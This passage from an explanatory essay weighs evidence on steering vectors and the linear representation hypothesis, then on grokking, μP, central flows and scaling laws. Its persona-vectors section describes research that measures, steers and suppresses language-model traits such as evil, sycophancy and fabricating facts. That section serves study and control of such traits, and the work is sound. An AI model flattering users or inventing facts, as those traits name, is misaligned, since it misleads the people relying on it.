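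The formal results also cover only the last layer, while researchers often steer in the middle of a model, where the case for linear directions rests on experiments. One of the best known examined a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes of its activations identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. This was a real discovery about the network, but if researchers may redefine a concept whenever it fails to look linear, the hypothesis that concepts are linear becomes very hard to disprove. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

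### Reasoning backward from success

The hypothesis implies that steering can work. Many people also reason in the opposite direction, from successful steering to the hypothesis:

1. Researchers computed a vector from prompts that differ in a concept.
2. Adding the vector made the model's output show more of the concept.
3. A vector has this effect only if it is the direction by which the model represents the concept.
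4. Therefore the model represents the concept by that direction.

Papers sometimes cite the same result both as evidence for the linear hypothesis and as work that assumes it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one direction in its activations. Lee and colleagues list this work in both categories.

The words "only if" are the weak point. Suppose later layers in the worked example use only the first number to determine politeness. Adding (3, 2) raises that number by 3, but so does adding (3, 0), (3, −5) or any other vector that starts with 3. All of these would steer politeness equally well, though only (3, 0) points along the axis the model uses.

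Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors from seven kinds of training prompt. Cosine similarities between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. No kind of prompt was clearly better than the others, and behaviors that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the rest. Braun suggests that some of the vectors differ because they come from activations just before the answer and others from activations just after it, when the model is predicting a different token. That explanation is reasonable, but nearly perpendicular vectors cannot all be the single direction that represents a behavior.

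Successful steering supports the causal claim that adding a particular vector at a particular layer changes a particular behavior. The claim that the model represents the concept with that vector is about what is present in the model, and it needs evidence against other explanations of why the steering worked.

### Correlated concepts and answer letters

One such explanation is that the vector pushes on something correlated with the concept. In a well-known example from word vectors, "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "homemaker". Adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to change the gender of "programmer" therefore also changes the profession.

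Tan and colleagues found a less obvious problem in steering by multiple-choice questions. They had labeled the two answers A and B at random so that any general preference for a letter would cancel out of the average. Even with this balancing, the models were easier to steer toward a behavior when its answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The favored letter varied by behavior. In some datasets these biases explained much of the variation in steering's effect from question to question, but in others most of that variation remained unexplained.

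Tan and colleagues infer that in many cases a steering vector may not correspond to the intended concept. A vector can make a model choose the honest-sounding answer more often partly because of how the answer is labeled, and this would not show in a score averaged over all the questions.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can succeed through a part of the network that normally does nothing. They studied patching, which is related to steering and replaces the part of an activation that lies along some direction with the corresponding part from another input.

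Their smallest example is a network that returns its input $x$. Its three hidden units always hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on the output. An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we copy the third unit's value from the second run into the first, we get (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be.

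Now patch along the direction halfway between the first unit and the second, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. With $h$ for the original hidden values and $h'$ for those of the other run, the result is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again, so this patch works as well as copying the third unit. But the network never uses the second unit when it runs normally. The patch took information about the other input from the first unit and carried it to the dormant second unit, which could affect the output.

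Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off before naming the person John hands the milk to, GPT-2 can fill in "Mary". It does so partly by using information about which name came first. The researchers used optimization to find a direction for this information in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier research, contributed almost nothing to the task. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the entire layer did not reduce the preference at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, had an effect of 140.7%, which reversed the preference. The same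 check lowered this effect only to 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these are discoveries about how networks spread information over many units, not illusions. They applied the check to the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful one. It failed the check, because removing the part that the output weights ignore gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

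The figure of 1.8 comes from using what is left of the faithful direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and restoring that length gives an output of 5. But the dormant direction also gives 5 at length 1, and at its reduced length it gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful direction's 1.8. So the reply is right that the check cannot identify the faithful direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions.

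The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, since replacing the whole layer had no comparable effect. Wu and colleagues reply that patching along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think a shift of nearly half is substantial when several parts of a model contribute to one answer. Either way, the direction is poor evidence of how GPT-2 normally tracks the names.

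Steering vectors computed from averages are less prone to this problem. In the small network, the difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), with a 0 for the dormant unit because its value never changed. A vector found by optimization could still change that unit. Any vector, if scaled up enough, can also push activations outside their usual range, where later layers may respond differently.

### How reliably steering works

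Steering often changes behavior as intended only on average. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with two chat models, and in several datasets the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other. Vectors also tended to work less well when the instructions that came with the question changed. Braun later found that about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way in one of the same models, with rates between 3% and 50% for individual behaviors.

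*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts and two small Gemma models. Another language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. *AxBench* also measured how well each method detects a concept in a passage. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

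| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

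The difference in means, which is the steering vector from the worked example, was the best method for detecting concepts but was far worse than prompting at steering. The linear probe was almost as good at detection but barely steered. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large collection. Choosing the autoencoder's features with labeled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

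In the middle layers of these models, a direction can carry plenty of information about a concept without being a good way to produce it, even though the formal version of the linear hypothesis ties measuring a concept to changing it. Detecting a concept may not require much understanding of it, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Prompting is also a useful comparison for the inference from successful steering to how a model represents a concept. It controlled the models best, but nobody concludes from this that the model represents the concept as the words of the prompt.

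Poor steering is equally weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept, because the researchers may have used the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low scores partly to inaccurate automatic labels for their features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead selected and labeled the features with supervision in *Steering LLMs?*, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

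### Days of the week

Language models represent some concepts as circles or spirals rather than as single directions. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Other researchers have found numbers arranged in spirals. These cases refute the strong version of the linear hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction.

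When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, no single vector can mean "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps lead back to the start, so their average is zero. The usual method of averaging the steps would therefore give no steering vector, even though the model represents the order of the days.

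Steering toward one particular day could still work on a model that represents days on a circle. A long enough push in Tuesday's direction brings the activation closer to Tuesday than to any other day, wherever on the circle it starts. Someone who inferred the model's representation from that success would get it wrong.

The circle lies in a plane, so a defender can correctly reply that two linear coordinates describe it. But the concept the model has to represent is position in the week, which is an angle, and adding a fixed vector does not shift every angle by the same amount.

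Knowing in advance which concepts a model represents linearly would help. Merullo and colleagues, whom Lee and colleagues cite, found linear representations for relations whose words often appear together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for those whose words appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives. Unlike a list of successes, an account like this gives a condition under which linearity should fail, which researchers can check on untested relations.

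### Predicting which behaviors resist steering

Braun looked for signs in the training activations that a behavior will be hard to steer. One sign is that the individual differences agree poorly with their average. In the worked example, the differences (2, 2) and (4, 2) have cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 with the steering vector (3, 2). The differences (5, −1) and (1, 5) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.71, so they give less reason to believe that politeness has a single direction.

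The other sign is how clearly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for their average positions along it and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ for the variances, the measure is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Across the 36 behaviors, better agreement and better separation were both associated with stronger steering and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Even for the easiest behaviors to steer, the individual difference vectors were about twice as long as their average. The average is shorter because the vectors point in different directions, and a factor of two corresponds to a typical angle of roughly 60 degrees between a difference vector and the steering vector. For the hardest behaviors, the factor was more than four, which corresponds to an angle of over 75 degrees.

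Both signs could be useful predictors, because they require only the training prompts, and Braun measured steering on other prompts. But Braun found the pattern in a single model, in behaviors that Tan and colleagues had already shown to vary. A stronger test would be to use the signs to rank new behaviors in a new model before steering any of them. Separation might fail that test, since Bas and Novak later found that it does not consistently track steering success in other settings.

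Braun's comparison of prompts also counts against agreement as an explanation. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough to give almost the same vector as 500. If disagreement caused the failures, the resulting vectors should have steered better, but they didn't. Perhaps the differences agreed only because every prompt for a behavior now contained the same instruction, and the model's representation of the behavior was as scattered as before. Agreement could then help predict whether steering works without being the cause.

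Braun concludes that some behaviors have no single direction for a vector to follow. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit two other explanations that Tan and colleagues mention. Some of the datasets may be poor, and some may combine several behaviors.

### Overlapping concepts and the cylinder

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts can be controlled independently. In their counterexample, a model stores three independent concepts in two numbers. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three concept directions can't all be perpendicular. They might be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A step of length 1 along any of these moves the activation back by 0.5 along each of the other two.

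The argument holds for any number of dimensions, so perfectly independent control is impossible in a model with more concepts than dimensions. The practical effect depends on the size of the overlaps. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a step along one would hardly move the activation along the other. Many small overlaps can add up, and related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do, but the counterexample does not show that steering fails because of overlap.

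When concept directions overlap, the same difference between two activations can also come from different combinations of concepts. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so one unit of the first concept gives the same vector as two units of the first plus one unit of each of the others. Gao and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that nobody can reliably tell whether steering will succeed on an input if they know only the steering vector and the difference between the input's present activation and one that expresses the concept.

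They use the cylinder to describe what happens around each input. Its axis runs from the present activation to one that expresses the concept in fluent text. A steering vector computed from other inputs points partly along this axis and partly to the side. The sideways directions fall into sectors, some of which help the concept appear while others delay it. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have opposite results.

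Gao and colleagues derived three consequences and tested them with 100 concepts, first on two models and later on a larger one.

- *The sideways part should make the concept appear sooner and the text break down sooner.* When they shrank it, both happened later. This shows that the sideways part has an effect. But shrinking it also makes the whole vector shorter, and a weaker push would act later under almost any theory.
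- *Steerability should depend on the angle $\theta$ between the steering vector and the axis, in proportion to $\sin^m\theta \cos^{k-m}\theta$.* The theory does not give values for $m$ and $k$, so Gao and colleagues tried many and looked for the best correlation. They count a single peak as support, wherever it falls. These exponents play the same role as the adjustable flatness of the sun in the rival explanation of Mercury's orbit.
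- *Inputs with similar axes should not respond similarly to the same vector.* The correlation was −0.03 in one of the first models and 0.02 in the larger one, neither distinguishable from zero. A strong correlation would have been a serious problem for the theory, so the test carried some risk. But noisy measurements or a poor measure of similarity would also produce a correlation near zero.

They also mapped the cylinder directly by optimizing vectors for an input and measuring the loss along and around the resulting axis. They repeated this with random directions as a control. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the optimized axis and 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for the random directions, so the pattern is not a by-product of the mapping procedure. However, optimization picks out directions that change the loss, so the loss should vary more along them whether or not the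 theory is true.

So far, the cylinder theory mostly explains failures that were already known. If steering works on an input, the explanation is that the vector fell in a helpful sector, and if it fails, that the vector fell in an unhelpful one. Researchers could instead map the sectors around an input first, then predict which of several new steering vectors will fail on it. The proof does not rule out such predictions, because the map contains more information than the two vectors do.

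### What the same methods find in untrained networks

Tests on untrained networks undermined the comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning in GPT, and they have also cast doubt on other methods of interpreting models. According to Makelov and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues tested a popular family of methods for highlighting the pixels that influenced an image classifier, and found that the results hardly depended on whether the classifier had been trained.

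In 2025, Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights and having a language model describe the features. By the usual automatic scores, these features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This can happen because a random transformer still passes on information about which words are in the text, and an autoencoder can pick out a feature that responds to one word or a few.

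The result supports Joshi and colleagues' warning about automatic scores, but it does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. It also has little bearing on steering, because an untrained model produces gibberish with or without a steering vector, so steering cannot make it more polite. A more useful control for steering is to add a vector of the same length in a random direction or for a different concept. If that vector works equally well, the intended concept had little to do with the success.

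### Persona vectors

The best evidence that a steering direction captures something about a concept comes from predictions about situations that weren't used to compute it. *Persona Vectors*, published by Anthropic in 2025, is an example. The researchers started with written descriptions of character traits, including evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, a language model wrote instructions that encourage it and instructions that discourage it. The trait's persona vector was the difference in average activations between the answers produced under the two sets of instructions.

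The researchers successfully steered models with these vectors and also used them to make predictions. An activation's position along a vector at the end of a prompt predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. When the researchers fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in activations along each vector tracked how much the trait had grown. They could estimate this growth before training by comparing where the training answers and the model's own answers fell along the vector.

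They also tried adding a trait's vector *during* fine-tuning on data that would normally strengthen the trait. If the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, training should change the weights less in that direction. The finished model did show less of the trait when run without the vector.

None of these results were used to build the vectors, and any of them could have come out differently. They make it much less likely that the vectors capture only an accident of the original instructions. But they don't show that one particular direction is the model's representation of evil. A vector that points partly along whatever the model uses would also predict successfully, and vectors for the *other* traits did predict the changes to some extent, though less well than the matching one.

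## Theories that went on to predict new results

Persona vectors gained support by predicting behavior that wasn't used to compute them. A few theories of how networks train also began as explanations of what researchers had already seen, and later passed similar tests. One concerns grokking, a long-delayed jump in test accuracy.

### Grokking and efficient circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The task has 12,769 possible questions, and a network can either memorize the answers in its training set or learn a general method. Varma and colleagues call the internal mechanism for either one a circuit.

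They trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty, the total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

Even after the network answers every training question correctly, it can lower the first term by giving the right answers higher scores. That usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term. An efficient circuit produces high scores with small weights. On this account, the memorizing circuit comes first because it is quicker to learn. The generalizing circuit develops slowly but is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorizing circuit, and test accuracy rises when the generalizing circuit takes over.

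Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a general method handles new examples without additional weight. Suppose memorizing takes one unit of weight for every 200 examples, and the general method always takes eight units. Memorizing then takes five units for 1,000 examples and 20 units for 4,000. The two methods take the same weight at 1,600 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

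This led them to predict something that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient again, so the network should lose its ability to answer new questions. They called this ungrokking, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. As they shrank the remaining dataset, final test accuracy fell abruptly from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The theory also implied that the strength of weight decay should not affect this final accuracy, because weight decay penalizes both circuits alike, and the curves for different strengths did almost coincide.

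These predictions could easily have failed. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but Varma and colleagues only removed examples, and the network already answered the remaining ones perfectly. They also tested the proposed cause more directly. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that had generalized did not.

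The other new behavior they predicted, semi-grokking, is weaker evidence for the theory. The theory said that a network near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 training runs ended this way. But the theory also allowed a network to settle on just one circuit, so it would still have fit the results if no runs had ended in a mixture.

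The main difficulty is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits. The problem grew when networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) grokked addition and subtraction while the overall size of their weights kept increasing. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a similar result by Kumar and colleagues and concludes that shrinking weights are not necessary for grokking.

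Other results seem to favor an explanation based on weight size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, at one strength of weight decay, networks grokked when their weights reached a size of about 49, even though a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time this took by a factor of seven. But the critical size rose to 63 with weaker weight decay and also depended on the size of the problem. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a similar threshold in five networks of equal width, with a spread of about 15%. These regularities show when grokking occurs under weight decay, but not that one circuit is replacing another.

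Growing weights don't refute the efficiency theory either, because a network's weights can grow while its scores per unit of weight rise. But defending the theory this way would require measuring the efficiency of both circuits in networks trained without weight decay. Until someone does that, the evidence supports the theory only for small networks trained with weight decay on tasks like modular addition.

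### Copying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Training a very large model dozens of times to find the best learning rate is too expensive, so engineers want to tune a small model and copy its settings. Yang and Hu derived a set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP, from a theory of infinitely wide networks. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used the theory to predict that, under these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow network would be close to the best for a wide one.

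A network with one input $x$ and no ReLU shows why width matters. Each of its $n$ hidden units has an incoming weight $u_i$ and an outgoing weight $v_i$, so its output is $x \sum_i u_i v_i$. In the standard setup, the incoming weights start at a typical size of 1 and the outgoing ones at $1/\sqrt{n}$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to each $u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the example and the loss. The new output is

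$$x \Big( \sum_i u_i v_i + \theta \sum_i u_i^2 + \theta \sum_i v_i^2 + \theta^2 \sum_i u_i v_i \Big).$$

The sum of the $u_i^2$ is about $n$. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the second term is therefore about 10 in a network 100 units wide and about 1,000 in one 10,000 units wide. A learning rate that works for the first network will be much too large for the second.

μP starts the outgoing weights at a typical size of $1/n$, divides their learning rate by $n$, and multiplies the learning rate of the incoming weights by $n$. The second and third terms are then both about 0.1 at either width. A lower learning rate for the whole network would also prevent the explosion, but the incoming weights of a wide network would then hardly change during training.

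Experiments supported μP's prediction that the best training settings stay nearly the same as a network gets wider. When the width of a small image network increased from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold under the standard setup and stayed almost the same under μP. For a translation model, copying settings from a version a quarter as wide made training break down under the standard setup. Copying them under μP gave a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 from tuning the full model directly with the same amount of computation.

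The largest test copied settings from a model with 40 million weights to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning used only 7% as much compute as the final training run. The larger model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison was not clean, because the second model used a different type of attention by mistake and had lower numerical precision. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, could not be copied because they depend on the amount of data, and the best scale for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks.

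*Tensor Programs V* acknowledged that its theory didn't explain why the best learning rate should settle before performance does as models get wider. Copying a small model's learning rate to a larger one is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best rate to have settled, but wider models still perform better. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast the rate has to settle. Suppose the loss approaches its limit at infinite width like $n^{-\alpha}$ and the best learning rate approaches its own limit like $n^{-\beta}$. The loss is roughly quadratic near the best rate, so a small error in the rate raises the loss by an amount about proportional to the square of that error. Copying the rate therefore beats tuning the large model directly only if $\beta > \alpha/2$.

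μP does not guarantee this. In one artificial problem, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so tuning smaller networks would have been misleading. They suggest that copying works in practice because a few directions in each layer account for most of the fall in the loss and behave alike at every width, while the extra gains of wide networks come from the many other directions. Their measurements on language models fit this idea, but it is still a conjecture.

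### Whether μP works for the reason its theory gives

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the assumptions behind μP in language models. The theory assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. An update of a given relative size would then change a wide layer's output more, so μP makes relative updates smaller in wider layers. In practice the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width, so for most of training wide layers do not need smaller relative updates.

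Weight decay turned out to correct the mistake. With the usual optimizer, the relative size of updates eventually depends on $\sqrt{\eta \lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. In a network 16 times wider, μP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, relative updates eventually become a quarter as large, and the best learning rate no longer carries over well in long runs. Several groups had already found that it carries over better when they multiplied $\lambda$ by 16, which keeps $\eta \lambda$ unchanged and so cancels μP's reduction in relative updates later in training.

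Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly helps by keeping the first updates small. Engineers often do this deliberately with warmup, which means starting with a low learning rate and raising it. When Kosson and colleagues replaced μP's scaling with a suitably shaped warmup, the learning rate again carried over well, although the warmup needed tuning and training was less stable at high rates. Simply lengthening the ordinary warmup did not work.

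Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced most of the benefit to a different part of the network, the embedding layer, which looks up the initial list of numbers for each token. They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard setup that lowers every layer's learning rate as the network gets wider. μP does not lower the embedding layer's rate. When they stopped lowering it in the standard setup, hyperparameters transferred about as well as with μP, and when they lowered it in μP, training became unstable again. They ran each setting only once, on models of up to about a billion weights.

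The two results are compatible because the comparison networks differed. Kosson and colleagues' standard network kept the same learning rate in every layer as it grew, so its embedding layer already learned at full speed, unlike the one in Kalra and Barkeshli's network.

The original theory is therefore partly right. μP does not scale the embedding layer's learning rate with width because looking up a token involves no sum over the width, and the experiments confirmed that this choice matters. But μP predicted learning rates successfully even though one of its main assumptions, the reason for shrinking updates in the hidden layers, holds only at the start of training and fails for most of a typical run.

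### The average path of gradient descent

The discovery that training settles at the edge of stability left open why it does not break down when the sharpness passes the limit of $2/\eta$. In the explanation that Damian and colleagues gave in 2023, overshooting itself reduces the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) built on this explanation.

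A loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} y x^2 - 0.02\, y.$$

The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$. While $x$ is near zero, raising $y$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the landscape sharper. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stability limit for $y$ is 20. Once $y$ passes it, $x$ changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. When $x^2$ exceeds 0.04, the first term outweighs the second, and gradient descent lowers $y$ again. For $y$ to stay near 20, $x^2$ must average 0.04.

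Cohen and colleagues turned this into an equation for the average path of the weights, which they call a central flow. With $S$ for the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ for the average squared size of the jumps, the version for jumps in one direction is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \Big[ \nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sigma^2 \, \nabla S(w) \Big], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\, \nabla S(w) \cdot \big(-\nabla L(w)\big)}{\lVert \nabla S(w) \rVert^2}.$$

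They chose $\sigma^2$ so that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, as it does in real training, so the match in sharpness is accommodation. But they did not fit the equation to the path of the weights, the average loss or the size of the jumps. It predicted all three closely in networks of six designs, including image networks and a transformer. The ordinary equation for gradient descent with tiny steps drifted far from the real path once the jumps began.

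They also derived a central flow for RMSProp, a relative of Adam. According to this flow, RMSProp avoids sharp regions, where it would have to take small steps. When they removed this effect from the flow's equation, the simulated path entered sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. This is good evidence about the equation and, because the full equation tracked RMSProp well, indirect evidence about RMSProp itself.

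The theory becomes less accurate at high learning rates, after very large jumps, and in networks with abrupt functions such as ReLU. It covers only full-batch training, and solving the equations takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues tested it only on small networks. They have not proved that the averaging is valid or explained why sharpness tends to rise. Still, they compared the theory with measurements throughout training, so there were many points at which an error in its account of the jumps could have appeared.

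### Forecasts without an explanation

Scaling laws also make accurate numerical predictions, but they offer no account of the cause. Kalra and Barkeshli, for example, describe the best loss that a model of width $n$ can reach by

$$L(n) = L_\infty + A n^{-\alpha},$$

and choose the three constants to fit measured losses. If $L_\infty = 2$, $A = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is 2.4 at width 100 and 2.2 at width 400, and the curve forecasts 2.1 at width 1,600. The forecast may be excellent, but nothing in the formula explains why $\alpha$ is 0.5.

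This became a practical problem when developers used scaling laws to decide how large a model to train. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the available computation. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the exponent to about 0.5, which means that model size and text should each grow about threefold for the same increase in computation. Their model with 70 billion weights outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion trained with about the same computation.

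Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each training run. The formula did not include the schedule, so nobody could have used it to predict the effect of changing it. By Woodward's standard, we can use a scaling law to answer few questions other than those about a larger model trained in the same way.

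### Theories that fitted without predicting

Theories of why large networks do well on new data had the opposite weakness: they offered reasons but predicted poorly. Many of them say that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests, and each measures simplicity by some property, such as the size of the weights or the flatness of the loss around them. Networks that are simpler by that measure should have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

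In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 image networks trained with different settings. Some measures based on flatness tracked the gap fairly well, but several based on the size of the weights tended to fall as the gap grew. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues found that every measure, including those that did well on average, wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink for at least one change of settings.

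In 2023, Gastpar and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why a universal measure has been so hard to find. For networks with many more weights than they need, no guarantee computed only from the training data and the trained network can be accurate for every training method and every source of data. A measure could still work within a narrower scope, but whoever proposes it would have to state that scope.

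### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues cite μP, the edge of stability and scaling laws in arguing that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They call this theory learning mechanics and want it to resemble physics. By their criteria, it should start from first principles, make quantitative statements and predict measurements. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, and be intuitive, useful and explicit about where it breaks down.

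None of the three theories meets all of these criteria yet. Central flows are quantitative and predictive, but they assume the rise in sharpness without explaining it and require too much computation for everyday use. μP is useful and mathematical, but some of its assumptions fail in practice. The circuit account of grokking predicts that a critical dataset size exists but gives no way to calculate it from first principles.

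Simon and colleagues also point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, mathematical limits such as infinite width, and behavior that recurs across many systems. The solvable networks and limits show that theory is possible for some networks, but they count as evidence about real networks only when their predictions carry over. μP illustrates both how much can carry over and how much can go wrong in the process.

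They answer the objection that neural networks are black boxes by saying that nothing about training is hidden and that the real obstacle is complexity. They do not expect a theory to describe every detail, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. Like LeCun, they accept that theory often follows practice, but they add that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than the steam engine. These replies show that a predictive theory is not hopeless, but the stronger claim in their title, that there *will* be one, depends on the successes continuing.

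### Whether usefulness is a mark of truth

Jeffares and van der Schaar prefer to judge theories by their practical value. By that standard, μP ranks first of the three theories, while a theory of grokking has little value unless we can learn something from it about other networks.

They do think research on such oddities can be useful indirectly. One of their examples is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gains weights. It rarely appears in practice because standard precautions against overfitting tend to remove it, but it made researchers reconsider how memorization affects performance on new data. Through work on grokking, Prieto and colleagues found a numerical flaw in softmax and designed a more stable version.

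Usefulness is a reasonable way to choose research topics but an unreliable sign that a theory is true. μP has been extremely useful even though its account of the hidden layers is wrong for most of training. Central flows describe small networks very accurately but so far have not saved anyone any computation.

A theory that keeps working on new models and at new sizes is unlikely to be wrong about everything, and μP was right about the embedding layer. But engineers could not tell from its success which part was right. An engineer who trusted the whole theory would have kept the relative updates of wide networks small throughout training and got worse results than one who let weight decay cancel the reduction.

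### A list chosen with hindsight

All three theories involve quantities that researchers can measure, such as dataset size, learning rate or sharpness, so a failure would have been visible. Each also implied something about a situation that had not been used to build it. Later researchers could therefore find out where the theories stop working, which nobody could do for "internal covariate shift" until critics defined it.

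These features do not guarantee success. Varma and colleagues list several rival explanations of grokking, based on causes such as spikes in the loss, the scale of the starting weights, and a random walk among equally good solutions. A list of theories chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often post hoc theories go on to predict new results. Simon and colleagues' survey has a similar bias, since Cohen, who worked on central flows, and Ghosh, who worked on learning rate transfer, helped write it.

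Hindsight weakens the evidence for these theories less because they predicted new results. One correct prediction about grokking might have been luck, but luck is a poor explanation for a sharp drop in accuracy that stayed in the same place when the weight decay changed. However, Varma and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues tested their own theories, and readers cannot know which predictions they tried but did not report. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration and more effort to reconcile competing explanations. Outside researchers have scrutinized μP the most of the three theories, and they found that it works partly for reasons other than those the theory gives.

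## Why trust in an alignment technique depends on why it works

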